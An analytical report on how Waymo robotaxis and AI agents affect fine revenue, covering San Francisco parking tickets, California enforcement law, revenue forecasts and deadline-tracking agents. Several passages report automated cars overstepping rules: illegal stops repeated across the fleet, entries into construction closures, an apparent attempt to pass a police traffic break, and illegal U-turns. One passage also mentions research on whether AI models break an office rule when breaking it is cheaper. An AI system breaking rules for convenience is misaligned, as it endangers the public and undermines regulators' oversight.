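Driverless cars sometimes break parking rules. San Francisco gave 8,309 parking tickets to cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. This contradicts an assumption behind the imaginary town used earlier to show how fine revenue falls, which was that the machines never break a rule. The reason for assuming this was that software controls how fast a driverless car goes and where it stops, so it doesn't need the threat of a ticket that makes people slow down for speed cameras.

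There is much less evidence on moving offences, such as speeding or running a red light. California police could not cite a driverless car for these until July 2026, and they still can't fine one. A government can therefore lose fine revenue when automated vehicles replace human drivers, even if the vehicles break rules too.

### San Francisco's 8,309 tickets

Waymo has received more than 8,300 parking tickets, according to city data in Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines totaled $957,008, or about $115 each. In all of 2024, Waymo received 589 tickets and $65,065 in fines.

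Waymo's fleet grew quickly over the same period, but the number of tickets it received grew faster. The company had about 300 cars in San Francisco in 2024, according to heise's *Waymo*. Gazetteer SF puts its fleet in the wider Bay Area at more than 800 cars in August 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later.

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per week | Cars | Tickets per car, at a yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
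| 2024 | 589 | 11 | About 300 | About 2 |
| 2025 | 4,178 | 80 | Over 800 | About 5 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | 4,131 | 145 | Over 1,200 | About 6 |

The rates per car are rough because each fleet count is from a single point in time, and the fleets were growing fast. Some of the Bay Area cars work outside San Francisco, so the cars in the city may get more tickets each than the table shows.

San Francisco also tickets human drivers often, issuing 1.2 million tickets in 2024, worth almost $119 million. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) puts the number of vehicles registered there at nearly 500,000, which works out at about 2.4 tickets per vehicle. The true figure for local cars is lower, because visitors get some of the tickets. Waymo's cars were close to that level in 2024 and now get at least twice as many.

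A robotaxi stops far more often than a private car, so human-driven taxis and delivery vans would make a fairer comparison, but no such figures seem to be public. Tickets per trip give some idea of how often Waymo gets caught. By September 2025, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing. If half of those trips were in San Francisco, Waymo got roughly one ticket for every 1,100 trips there.

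Many illegal stops probably don't lead to a ticket, because a parking officer has to see the car, and a robotaxi dropping off a passenger may be gone within a minute or two. The tickets show that Waymo's cars break parking rules regularly, but not how often.

Austin, Texas, has issued Waymo far fewer parking tickets. *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* (Popa, 2026) reports that the company received 83 tickets and $9,325 in fines there between the fleet's arrival in 2024 and July 2026, and has paid most of them. Sixty-four of the tickets were for stopping in tow-away zones. One car got a $519 fine for parking in a disabled space, and others got tickets for double parking or expired meters. The low total doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's cars park better in Austin, since it also depends on how many cars the company runs there and how closely the city enforces its parking rules.

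### Why the cars stop illegally

Waymo says its cars incur most of their parking violations after dropping off a rider, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A car typically pulls into a restricted zone if the only other option is a busy road or a spot far from the passenger's destination.

Herger argues that robotaxis in San Francisco have almost no choice but to stop illegally. A taxi there must stop within 12 inches of the kerb and keep clear of bus stops, fire hydrants, driveways and bike lanes, and private cars fill most of the remaining space. Human taxi drivers face the same shortage, so some of Waymo's tickets come from carrying passengers and would exist without automation.

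Other tickets look more like one mistake that the whole fleet repeats. About a quarter of the San Francisco tickets (2,038) were for stopping in zones reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses. Two addresses near Fisherman's Wharf, a major tourist area, account for 946 tickets. A human driver might learn to avoid a tour-bus bay after one or two fines, but cars that share a map will keep stopping there until somebody changes the map. Popa also attributes the tow-away tickets in Austin to a fault in the system. The clusters could also reflect popular destinations, or places that parking officers visit often.

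Waymo seems to have fixed at least one problem, parking during street cleaning. This was the largest category of tickets in 2024, with 138, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Slapped With 589 Parking Tickets In San Francisco Last Year*. It isn't among the most common violations in the newer data, even though the fleet has grown at least fourfold. Engineers can put a street cleaning timetable into a map, but it is harder to write a rule for whether a car may wait briefly in an empty bus bay when the passenger is already opening the door.

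The company has little financial reason to avoid the tickets. Its San Francisco fines averaged about $52,000 a month, or roughly 10 cents a trip if half of its California trips were in the city, and few passengers would walk an extra two blocks to save that much.

Waymo chose to let its cars stop in restricted zones when the alternatives are worse, and a much higher fine might change that choice. The fines are low, but that doesn't prove Waymo has decided to treat them as a business expense. The company told Gazetteer SF that it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes.

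It isn't clear that San Francisco should want driverless cars to always obey parking rules, because letting a passenger out at a forbidden kerb may be safer than doing so in a traffic lane. The measured harm was also small in 2024, when the city's transit workers lost a little over two hours of service time to illegally parked Waymos and collisions between Waymos and transit vehicles. The fleet has since grown, and that figure excludes delays to firefighters and other emergency crews.

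### Speeding and other moving offences

Speeding should be one of the easiest offences for a driverless car to avoid, because a map can store the speed limit and engineers can program the car never to exceed it. Parking rules, by contrast, depend on signs, kerb colours, the time of day and how long the car will stay. California requires companies to certify that their vehicles can comply with all the rules of the road before they may charge passengers for driverless rides.

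There is no good count of how often driverless cars speed. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, but police couldn't ticket its cars for moving offences then, so a clean record would be little evidence that they obeyed the rules. Crash reports can't provide a count either, because a crash by itself doesn't show who broke a rule. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video of a Waymo "speeding past traffic" on Interstate 280, but police were slowing the other cars, so the video doesn't show that the Waymo was over the limit.

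Driverless cars' compliance with speed limits matters most to small towns that depend on income from highway tickets, such as Henderson, Louisiana. Big cities earn income from parking tickets, and Waymo's record suggests that robotaxis will continue to get some.

There is better evidence that Waymos break other traffic rules. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that cars once known for extreme caution were making illegal U-turns and accelerating hard the moment a light turned green. Quick starts are usually legal, but they show the pressure on a robotaxi company to make its cars less cautious, since a car that is much more cautious than everyone else can hold up traffic. Making the car drive more like the people around it solves that problem but can also bring it closer to breaking the rules they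 break.

The most dangerous known failures involve temporary changes to the road. In November 2026, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, after which the company took corrective action. A map shows where the lanes normally are, but not that a crew closed one an hour ago. When three cars from one fleet make the same error, they probably share a fault, whereas three human drivers would each have had to miss the signs independently.

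Excessive caution can also break the law or obstruct other people. A power cut on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo seems to have had fewer than 1,500 cars in the whole Bay Area. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* instead describes about 1,500 stalled vehicles. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Waymo has since updated its software to handle traffic lights that have lost power.

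### Who can police cite when there is no driver?

A parking ticket goes to a vehicle's owner, so a city can fine Waymo like any other owner. Tickets for moving offences go to the driver instead, and the Washington Times reported in 2025 that this made robotaxis immune from them in California. It said parking tickets might be one of the only ways to fine robotaxis.

In 2024 California legislators considered a bill, AB 1777, that would have made manufacturers answer in traffic court for their vehicles' offences. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, objected. In *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024*, Jasperson (2024) wrote for the council that traffic penalties are meant for individuals. Courts collect unpaid fines by methods such as taking money from wages, and they may suspend a driver's licence, but it wasn't clear how to do either to a company.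 The council also expected that a faulty vehicle could get repeated tickets until the manufacturer fixed it, leaving the courts with many unpaid fines.

Legislators responded by removing the courts from the process, and the council dropped its opposition. Under the final law, an officer who sees a driverless car commit a traffic offence can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The system started on 1 July 2026, according to *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

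The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer has marked the car's behaviour as potentially dangerous. Under the same statute, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), a notice creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer can contest it.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that police could now cite companies for moving violations under new rules. However, these citations aren't fines. The California State Assembly points out that they carry no specified penalty and that it is unclear what the DMV will do when it receives one. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so it may have to rely on companies to report their own offences.

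A human driver in California pays an estimated $234 for the lowest-level speeding offence. If a robotaxi commits the same offence, the officer may spend just as long on the stop, but no government receives any money. New York and Philadelphia send speed-camera fines to a car's registered owner without establishing who was driving, and a similar law in California could make a robotaxi company pay.

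### Fines for blocking emergency crews

California has since passed a law, SB 1246, that will let cities and counties collect money from these companies. The table compares this law with the notices and with the freeway restriction that the DMV imposed on Waymo in November 2026.

| Measure | Start date | Penalty | Who receives the money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of noncompliance | 1 July 2026 | None specified | Nobody |
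| SB 1246: company fails to send a technician as required | 1 July 2028 | Up to $5,000 per violation | The city or county that sues |
| SB 1246: vehicle obstructs emergency or police operations for over 30 minutes | 1 July 2028 | Up to $10,000 per vehicle | The city or county that sues |
| Freeway restriction on Waymo | 11 November 2026 | Loss of freeway access | Nobody |

The governor signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, but it won't take effect until July 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). It will require companies to send a technician immediately after a crash or breakdown that blocks the road, or when an emergency official or dispatcher asks for one.

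The 30 minutes begin when an official requests the technician, not when the car first gets in the way. A car could therefore block a fire engine for 20 minutes before the request and another 30 after it without exposing the company to the $10,000 penalty.

A city attorney or county counsel has to sue for the penalty, and a court decides whether to impose it and how large to make it. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was a repeated problem, and it may consider causes outside the company's control.

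These conditions will probably keep the revenue small. Over 60 stalled vehicles had to be moved during the December 2025 power cut, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), an article for the association of California cities that supported the bill. If San Francisco had won the maximum penalty of $10,000 for 60 of them, it would have collected $600,000, about as much as it charges Waymo for parking in a year. Most of those cars probably wouldn't have qualified, because the penalty applies only to vehicles that interfere with emergency or police operations. Waymo could also have blamed the power cut.

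SB 1246 gives local governments a financial interest in suing because the money goes to whichever city or county brings the case. But lawsuits cost too much to be a good way to raise money from minor obstructions, and a company can avoid the larger penalty by clearing the car in time.

San Francisco may start imposing its own fines on driverless cars that interfere with emergency operations before 2028. A member of its Board of Supervisors was pushing for these fines in July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). SB 1246 leaves cities free to use their other enforcement powers.

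### Restricting the fleet instead of fining it

Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal response to a company that broke its rules was to suspend or revoke the company's permit. It did this to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after a crash in October 2023. A human hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented what happened after the first collision. Cruise never regained permission to run without human drivers, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

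The new regulations also let the DMV limit how many cars a company runs, where and when they drive, and how fast they go. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing its driverless cars on California freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the department considered the cars' repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV also acted because a Waymo had appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars slow all the vehicles behind them.

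Waymo said the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California's freeway ban will last until the company shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in its other markets, which the order doesn't cover. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once in 2026 because of safety problems (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

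Losing the freeways probably costs Waymo much more than $52,000 a month in parking fines does, so the order gives the company a stronger reason to fix its software. The order also makes sense as a safety measure, since one fault can affect every car in the fleet, and fining the cars one at a time would leave the rest on the road. But the state gives up any fine revenue by enforcing the rules this way, and it still has to pay people to investigate the incidents and decide when the cars can return.

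## How much would governments lose if most vehicles obeyed the rules?

If automated vehicles drove a quarter of all miles and never broke a rule, American local governments as a whole would lose about 0.1 percent of their revenue, but Henderson, Louisiana, would lose about 10 percent.

Forecasts published since 2015 show much larger potential losses, mainly because they include parking charges, fuel taxes and registration fees as well as fines. Revenue from these other sources may well shrink too, but for reasons that have little to do with whether cars obey the law.

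### What the early forecasts added up

Desouza, Swindell and colleagues (2015) gave an early warning in *Local government 2035*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank. They argued that automated vehicles obey the law and that this was "bad news for local government revenues". Their evidence was that Google's test cars had driven 1.7 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them the cars' fault. This record is some evidence about safety but very little about where the cars would park.

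Their main figure was the $161 million that Los Angeles raised from parking violations in a year. They gave no national total and didn't estimate how much any city would lose. Some of their other numbers look wrong. They said California cities collect an average of $40 million a year in towing fees. California has nearly 500 cities, so the total would be almost $20 billion, more than all state and local governments in the country collect in fines, fees and forfeitures. They also described $15,649 as the maximum fine for a first drunk-driving offence, but the newspaper headline they cited is about what a conviction can cost a driver.

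Two years later, Governing magazine's *How Driverless Cars Could Be a Big Problem for Cities* (2017) compiled what the 25 largest American cities collected from parking charges and fines, traffic tickets, cameras, fuel taxes, vehicle registration, licences and some other fees. The total was nearly $5 billion in fiscal 2016, or about $129 per resident. Lois Scott, a former chief financial officer of Chicago, told the magazine that cities would eventually lose an average of 10 to 15 percent of their operating revenue. Fines could explain only a small part of that loss, since they make up 0.38 percent of local governments' general revenue.

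*Will AVs Do Away with Traffic Fines and Fees?* (2021), from San José State University's Mineta Transportation Institute, focused more closely on fines. The institute estimated that traffic fines raise about $6 billion a year for states and municipalities. This seems to be a rough multiplication of the number of tickets by the average fine. Talbott's (2021) slides on the same research, which have the same title, give 112,000 tickets a day at an average of $150 each, or $6.1 billion a year if everyone pays in full. The slides then give the total as $7.5 billion, from a different website.

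An estimate of $6 billion is at least plausible. It would be about 43 percent of the $13.9 billion that state and local governments raised from all fines, fees and forfeitures in 2022, and about 0.13 percent of their general revenue. The institute also cited the $2.10 billion that Florida's motor vehicle department collected in fiscal 2019–20, about 2 percent of the state's budget, but that isn't all from fines. Such departments also collect registration and licence fees, and the owner of a driverless car still has to register it.

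### Most of the $5 billion wasn't fines

Governing's 25 cities received an average of $8.5 million each from traffic tickets, or about $213 million in total. That is 4 percent of the nearly $5 billion. Chicago, New York and Washington, DC, each reported about $100 million or more from traffic cameras, which adds roughly another 6 percent.

Parking fines are harder to separate from parking charges. Together they made up more than half of the total, according to Urbanism Next's *Special Report*, a summary of Governing's data. Harper and Samaras (2019), in *Bargain-Hunting Robocars Could Spell the End for Downtown Parking*, put the 25 largest cities' revenue from parking fees and taxes at $1.5 billion in 2016. If these figures cover the same cities, parking fines brought in at least about $1 billion more. Fines of all kinds would then come to about $1.5 billion, or 30 percent of the total.

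The table shows the fines that can be separated out in four cities. The totals for Chicago and Washington are Governing's per-resident figures multiplied by population. The first three rows leave out parking tickets, so the true share of fines is higher. The Seattle figures, from Harper and Samaras, cover only parking.

| City | Car-related revenue | Fines within it | Fines as a share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
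| Washington, DC | About $340 million | Cameras, about $100 million | About 30% |
| Chicago | About $670 million | Cameras, about $100 million | About 15% |
| New York | $1.2 billion | Cameras, about $100 million | About 8% |
| Seattle (parking only) | $97 million | Parking fines, $21 million | 22% |

Phoenix received $116.7 million in fuel taxes in a year, nearly 14 times what the average city in the survey got from traffic tickets. It will lose that money as cars become electric, whether people or computers drive them and whether or not they obey traffic laws. Fox (2019), in *How Autonomous Vehicles May Impact State Revenue*, a paper for Pew, expects automated vehicles to reduce states' fuel and sales tax revenue. Those losses would depend partly on how many vehicles people still buy.

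Parking revenue could fall because driverless cars don't need to wait near their passengers. Harper and Samaras simulated privately owned automated cars in Seattle, each looking for the cheapest place to park after dropping off its owner. At current prices, the cars left paid downtown lots for free spaces outside the centre. If every private car that parks downtown were automated, each would drive an extra 8.5 miles a day on average, and total driving in the Seattle region would rise by 2.5 percent. Seattle could lose much of the $76 million it gets from meters and parking lot taxes even if every car parked legally.

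Some driverless cars might not park at all. In Adam Millard-Ball's model of San Francisco, circling the streets slowly would be cheaper for them than paying for parking, and as few as 2,000 of them could slow downtown traffic to less than 2 miles an hour, according to Plautz (2019), in *Study*. Cars that never park can't get parking tickets, so some of the lost fines would result from less parking rather than from better compliance with the rules.

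The places most exposed to a fall in parking charges differ from those that depend on fines. In Rehoboth Beach, a resort town in Delaware, parking-related revenue supplied 30 percent of the budget in 2017, because most streets have meters and summer visitors fill the metered spaces. Governing also found 74 mostly small jurisdictions where parking revenue, fines, court fees and forfeited deposits together exceeded 10 percent of general revenue. That count includes both beach towns with meters and highway towns with speed traps, which robotaxis would affect in very different ways.

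### About one mile in 16,000

Waymo is by far the largest robotaxi company in the United States. In October 2026 it had roughly 4,000 cars and was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The cars are concentrated in a few places, with more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

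Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million driverless miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about 0.006 percent of the total. Including other companies' driverless cars would raise the figure slightly.

A quarter of all miles driven in America is over 4,000 times what Waymo drives now. Waymo's cars average about 50,000 miles a year each, so covering that distance would take around 16 million of them. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, which at the same mileage would do about 0.03 percent of American driving.

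How soon automated vehicles could account for a quarter of all miles driven depends almost entirely on their growth rate. Waymo plans to multiply its fleet by five in 14 months. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach a quarter of all miles in about six years. Its California rides grew by only 50 percent in the year to September 2026 (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and at that rate it would take about 20 years. Neither figure is a forecast, and six years looks very optimistic because Waymo would need to build and maintain millions of cars.

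Small highway towns may lose fine revenue later than big cities. Waymo operates in large urban areas. It resumed freeway driving at the end of July 2026 after a pause of more than two months, but stopped again in all its markets in November, when California barred its driverless cars from freeways. For now, its cars are not replacing any drivers who speed past Henderson on Interstate 10.

### What a quarter of all miles would cost

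The calculation behind the 0.1 percent and 10 percent figures is simple:

**Share of revenue lost = share of miles automated × share of revenue that comes from fines**

Local governments collected $8.3 billion in fines and forfeitures in 2022, or 0.38 percent of their general revenue, according to the Reason Foundation. A quarter of that is $2.1 billion, or about $6 per resident. The table shows the same calculation for some of the governments that depend most on fines. The percentages aren't exactly comparable, because those for the small places are shares of total revenue in fiscal 2023, while Chicago's is a share of its general fund in 2024.

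| Government | Fines and forfeitures | Share of revenue | Loss if 25% of miles are automated | Share of revenue lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All local governments | $8.3 billion | 0.38% | $2.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Chicago | $316 million | 7% | $79 million | 2% |
| Seat Pleasant, Maryland | $4.2 million | 24.7% | $1.05 million | 6% |
| Turner County, Georgia | $5.6 million | 35.9% | $1.4 million | 9% |
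| Henderson, Louisiana | $1.5 million | 41.6% | $378,000 | 10% |
| Poulan, Georgia | $426,000 | 49.0% | $107,000 | 12% |

These figures are probably too high. They count penalties for other offences, court fees and forfeited property as traffic or parking fines. They also assume that automated vehicles never break a rule. Talbott made the same assumption about parking in *How will State Motor Vehicle Violation Fines be Impacted*, but Herger reported that San Francisco has since charged Waymo $957,008 for 8,309 parking tickets.

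Another assumption is that fines fall in proportion to the amount of human driving. On a busy interstate, where police can't stop every speeder, revenue might fall later and more suddenly. Revenue from speed cameras would fall sooner, because they ticket nearly everyone who drives past above the speed threshold.

Automated vehicles also drive many miles that no person would have driven. Hubbard reports that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. If that share held when automated vehicles drove 25 of every 100 miles, about 12 of the 25 would carry nobody and only 13 would replace human driving. People would drive 75 miles instead of the 88 they would have driven otherwise, a fall of 15 percent rather than 25. Henderson's loss would shrink to about 6 percent of its revenue.

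Losses could exceed the figures in the table if, for example, the worst drivers switched first or the remaining drivers sped less. A national average of 25 percent could also mean 50 percent in San Francisco and almost none in rural Georgia.

A loss of this size wouldn't necessarily be a crisis. Henderson added nearly three times as much to its savings in fiscal 2023 as it would lose. Nationally, local fine revenue fell about 12 percent, from around $28 per resident before the pandemic to $24.77 in 2022, with almost no contribution from robotaxis. That is roughly half the percentage drop in the calculation.

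Poulan, Georgia, a town of about 770 people on US Route 82, has already lost much of its revenue from fines. In December 2009, after complaints from motorists, the state's transportation department raised the road's speed limit from 45 to 55 mph, which made driving at 54 mph legal. Poulan collected nearly $895,000 in fines and forfeitures in the year before the change and $492,000 in 2014, according to the Reason Foundation. The police chief attributed only part of the decline to the new limit, since residents had also complained that officers were neglecting their neighbourhoods.

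Poulan lost 45 percent of its fine revenue over those years, much more than the 25 percent in the calculation, and the town survived. But fines still supplied nearly half of its revenue in fiscal 2023.

### What governments would save

Cars that crash less would save governments money on emergency crews, medical care and other costs. Brookings' *Autonomous vehicles will have tremendous impacts on government revenue*, a 2015 follow-up to the earlier report, cites a federal estimate that public revenue pays for 7 percent of the cost of crashes, with 4 percent coming from the federal government and 3 percent from states and localities. Brookings estimated that governments would save $10 billion a year if self-driving cars eliminated these costs.

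On that basis, state and local governments would save about $4.3 billion a year if there were no crashes, or $1.1 billion if crashes fell by a quarter. Losing a quarter of all fines, fees and forfeitures would cost them $3.5 billion, and the $1.1 billion in crash savings would cover about a third of that. The Mineta Transportation Institute estimates traffic fines alone at $6 billion. Losing a quarter of those would cost $1.5 billion, and the savings would cover about 70 percent of it.

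That comparison is rough, because the crash figures are older than the fine figures and driverless cars still crash. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles. The state counts any contact, however minor, so this rate can't be compared directly with crash statistics for human drivers. But the collisions do show that saving the full $10 billion is unrealistic.

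Brookings also cites an estimate that self-driving vehicles would produce $211 billion a year in economic benefits if they made up half of all vehicles. It claims that much of this would reach governments but doesn't explain how. A commuter who spends less time in traffic is better off, but the city gets no money unless it can tax the gain.

Policing may offer larger savings. Governing expected lower enforcement and administration costs to offset much of the loss from traffic tickets. This seems reasonable for an average government. In the middle fifth of American counties, fines and forfeitures equal 7.4 percent of what local governments spend on police and courts. If a quarter of the fines disappeared, those governments could make up the loss by cutting police and court spending by less than 2 percent.

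A government that makes a profit on enforcement can less easily offset lost fines by cutting enforcement spending. Henderson would have to cut its public safety budget by nearly a third to offset the loss of $378,000. If its fines disappeared, even closing the police department wouldn't be enough, because the town collects more in fines than it spends on public safety. Turner County would need a cut of about 20 percent to offset the loss of a quarter of its fines.

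Most of these savings don't happen automatically. Police officers who no longer have to look for speeders could do more useful work, as NDTV (2016) suggested, but the city would still be paying their salaries. Residents would get better policing, but the budget shortfall would remain. The city saves money only if it employs fewer people or buys fewer cameras. Planetizen described a report that raised the possibility of job losses among parking officers and the court staff who handle traffic tickets.

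Camera programmes could shrink more easily than police departments. New York's speed cameras cost 62 cents for every dollar they raised from fiscal 2014 to 2023, so the city would avoid some of the loss if it could retire cameras as tickets fell. Until it retired them, it would still have to pay for cameras that issued only a few tickets.

The savings may also go to a different government from the one that loses the fines. In Indiana's county-level courts, for example, the county would avoid the work of collecting ticket payments, while the state would lose most of the revenue. Fewer hearings and shorter jail stays would also save counties money, since some spend nearly as much collecting from people who can't pay as they receive.

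### Nobody seems to have tested the forecasts

No budget study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared these forecasts with what cities have collected. Official estimates for new legislation don't provide this evidence either. A fiscal note in the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Autonomous Vehicles Regulated* (2026) lists a bill on driverless cars as having no effect on local budgets or tax revenue, but the note covers only the effects of the bill itself, not what would happen to fines if such cars became common.

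Fine revenue since the forecasts has given them little support so far. Speed cameras in Washington, DC, issued roughly $37.5 million in fines in 2014, according to AAA figures in The Durango Herald, which warned that driverless cars could leave some city budgets in "a deep hole". The city's traffic cameras, including those that catch other offences, raised $267.3 million in fiscal 2025. Los Angeles raised $105 million from all its fines in 2021, less than the $161 million that Desouza and colleagues had reported for parking alone. The pandemic and differences in accounting explain that gap better than robotaxis, which had not yet opened to the public there.

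Austin's transportation director, Robert Spillar, told Governing in 2017 that half of his revenue for improving capacity and operations came from a parking model that might be obsolete "in a dozen years", which would be 2029. Waymo now has just over 300 cars in the city.

Local officials are still only asking for plans. In November 2026, a Milwaukee County supervisor wanted the county to prepare for disruption to everything from its bus system to airport parking, according to Kilmer (2026) in *MKE County*. Buses and airport parking both bring in money from people who are following the rules. Phoenix's airports took in $75 million from parking in a single year, nearly nine times what the average large city got from traffic tickets.

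## What would AI agents do to late fees, filing penalties and contested tickets?

Driverless cars can reduce only the fines that come from driving and parking. Governments also penalise people for missing deadlines, such as those for meter payments, car registrations, court appearances and tax returns. Many of these people forgot or didn't open the letter, rather than choosing to break a rule. An AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a person or firm) could track the deadlines for them.

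Nobody seems to have measured how AI agents affect revenue from fines, so any estimate of their effect on public budgets has to be inferred from related research. Researchers have measured how far reminders reduce missed court dates, how many more people have sued without a lawyer since chatbots became common, and whether AI models obey a rule in a simulated office when breaking it is cheaper.

### Penalties for forgetting

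To prevent a late fee, an agent needs to know about the deadline and have permission to act and money to pay with. It could extend a parking session before it expires, which would replace a possible fine with a small user charge. It could renew a car's registration, although somebody would still have to take the car to any inspection. It could gather tax forms and file the return. But it can't do anything about a paper ticket left on a windscreen until the driver tells it about the ticket.

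The largest official totals are for federal taxes. The table uses the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* and covers income tax returns from individuals, estates and trusts in fiscal 2025. People such as the self-employed must pay estimated tax during the year because no employer withholds tax for them.

| Penalty | Number charged | Amount charged | Amount cancelled that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
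| Filing late | 4.0 million | $6.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Paying late | 24.3 million | $12.1 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Paying too little estimated tax | 15.7 million | $12.1 billion | $0.3 billion |

Together these penalties came to $30.6 billion, more than twice what all state and local governments raised from fines, fees and forfeitures in 2022. That figure is the amount charged rather than collected, and the IRS cancelled $6.7 billion of such penalties during the year. The agency's total for civil penalties of every kind was $1.25 trillion, but this is no guide to revenue because the agency cancelled an amount equal to 97 percent of it.

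The data don't show how many people were late because they forgot. Late filing looks like the easiest of the three for an agent to prevent. Late payment is harder to prevent, because many people don't have the money. At the end of the year, 4.9 million taxpayers were paying off debts in instalments, and penalties keep growing until they finish. An agent might recommend paying late if the penalty cost less than borrowing on a credit card.

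Cities could lose less than their late fees suggest, because an agent would also pay fines that some owners now never pay. In New York, an owner who misses the deadline for a $50 speed-camera ticket ends up paying either $75 or nothing. Automatic payment would cost the city money only if the city now collects from more than two-thirds of these owners. In Chicago, tickets with a late fee brought in more than half of speed-camera revenue in 2023, so the sums at stake can be large.

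### What reminders achieved in New York

Text-message reminders are the closest thing to a real test of a deadline-tracking agent. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) reports two field studies of people in New York City who had received a summons for a low-level offence. Missing the court date could lead to an arrest warrant, but the old summons form mentioned this only on the back.

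The new form put the court date and time at the top and printed the warning about a warrant in bold on the front. Police began using it between March and August 2016. The researchers estimate that it reduced missed appearances by 13.2 percent, according to The Regulatory Review's *Would You Remember Your Court Date?* (2021).

The text-message trial ran in 2017 and 2018 and involved 20,000 people who had given the police a phone number, according to J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court in New York*. One group received no messages, and the other three each got three texts in the week before the court date. One group's texts stressed the consequences of not appearing, another's helped people plan the trip, and the third's did both. The texts reduced missed appearances by 21 percent. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and the texts together led to 30,000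 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

The text-message result is the stronger of the two, since the groups differed only in the messages they received. But the reminders prevented only just over a fifth of missed appearances. An agent could do more than a text, such as pleading and paying online where a court allows it, but it couldn't give anyone a day off work to attend court.

The studies measured court attendance but not its effect on revenue. In a court like Ferguson's, which added charges each time someone missed a court date, better attendance would reduce revenue. Elsewhere it could increase revenue, because people who turn up may be more likely to pay. If late tax filers responded to agents as New Yorkers did to the new form and the texts, late-filing penalties would fall by $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion a year. This estimate is only an illustration, because people who file taxes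 late may have little in common with people who miss court.

### When contesting a ticket costs almost nothing

An agent that can pay a ticket can also dispute it. Software has helped people do this since at least 2015, when DoNotPay began as a chatbot for fighting traffic tickets, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It later expanded to other legal problems.

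The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human one. In January 2025, the FTC (2025) approved a final order requiring the company to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop making such claims without evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The case was about advertising, so it doesn't establish how often the company's ticket appeals succeeded.

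Newer evidence on individual tickets is anecdotal. InternetUA's *Три роки погроз судом* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a British case, describes a driver who used ChatGPT to fight a £100 parking charge. He had paid 16 minutes after arriving, which he blamed on a queue for a cash-only machine and a slow app download. The parking company dropped its claim, which had grown to about £300, a few weeks before the hearing. This was a private charge, not a government fine, and the driver might have won without AI.

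The evidence is better that AI is increasing the number of claims and appeals governments receive. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked at 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 cases in which officials or another credible source blamed AI for a surge in demand. The cases include Dutch residents' objections to municipal property valuations and claims in German social courts, some of which attribute much of a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

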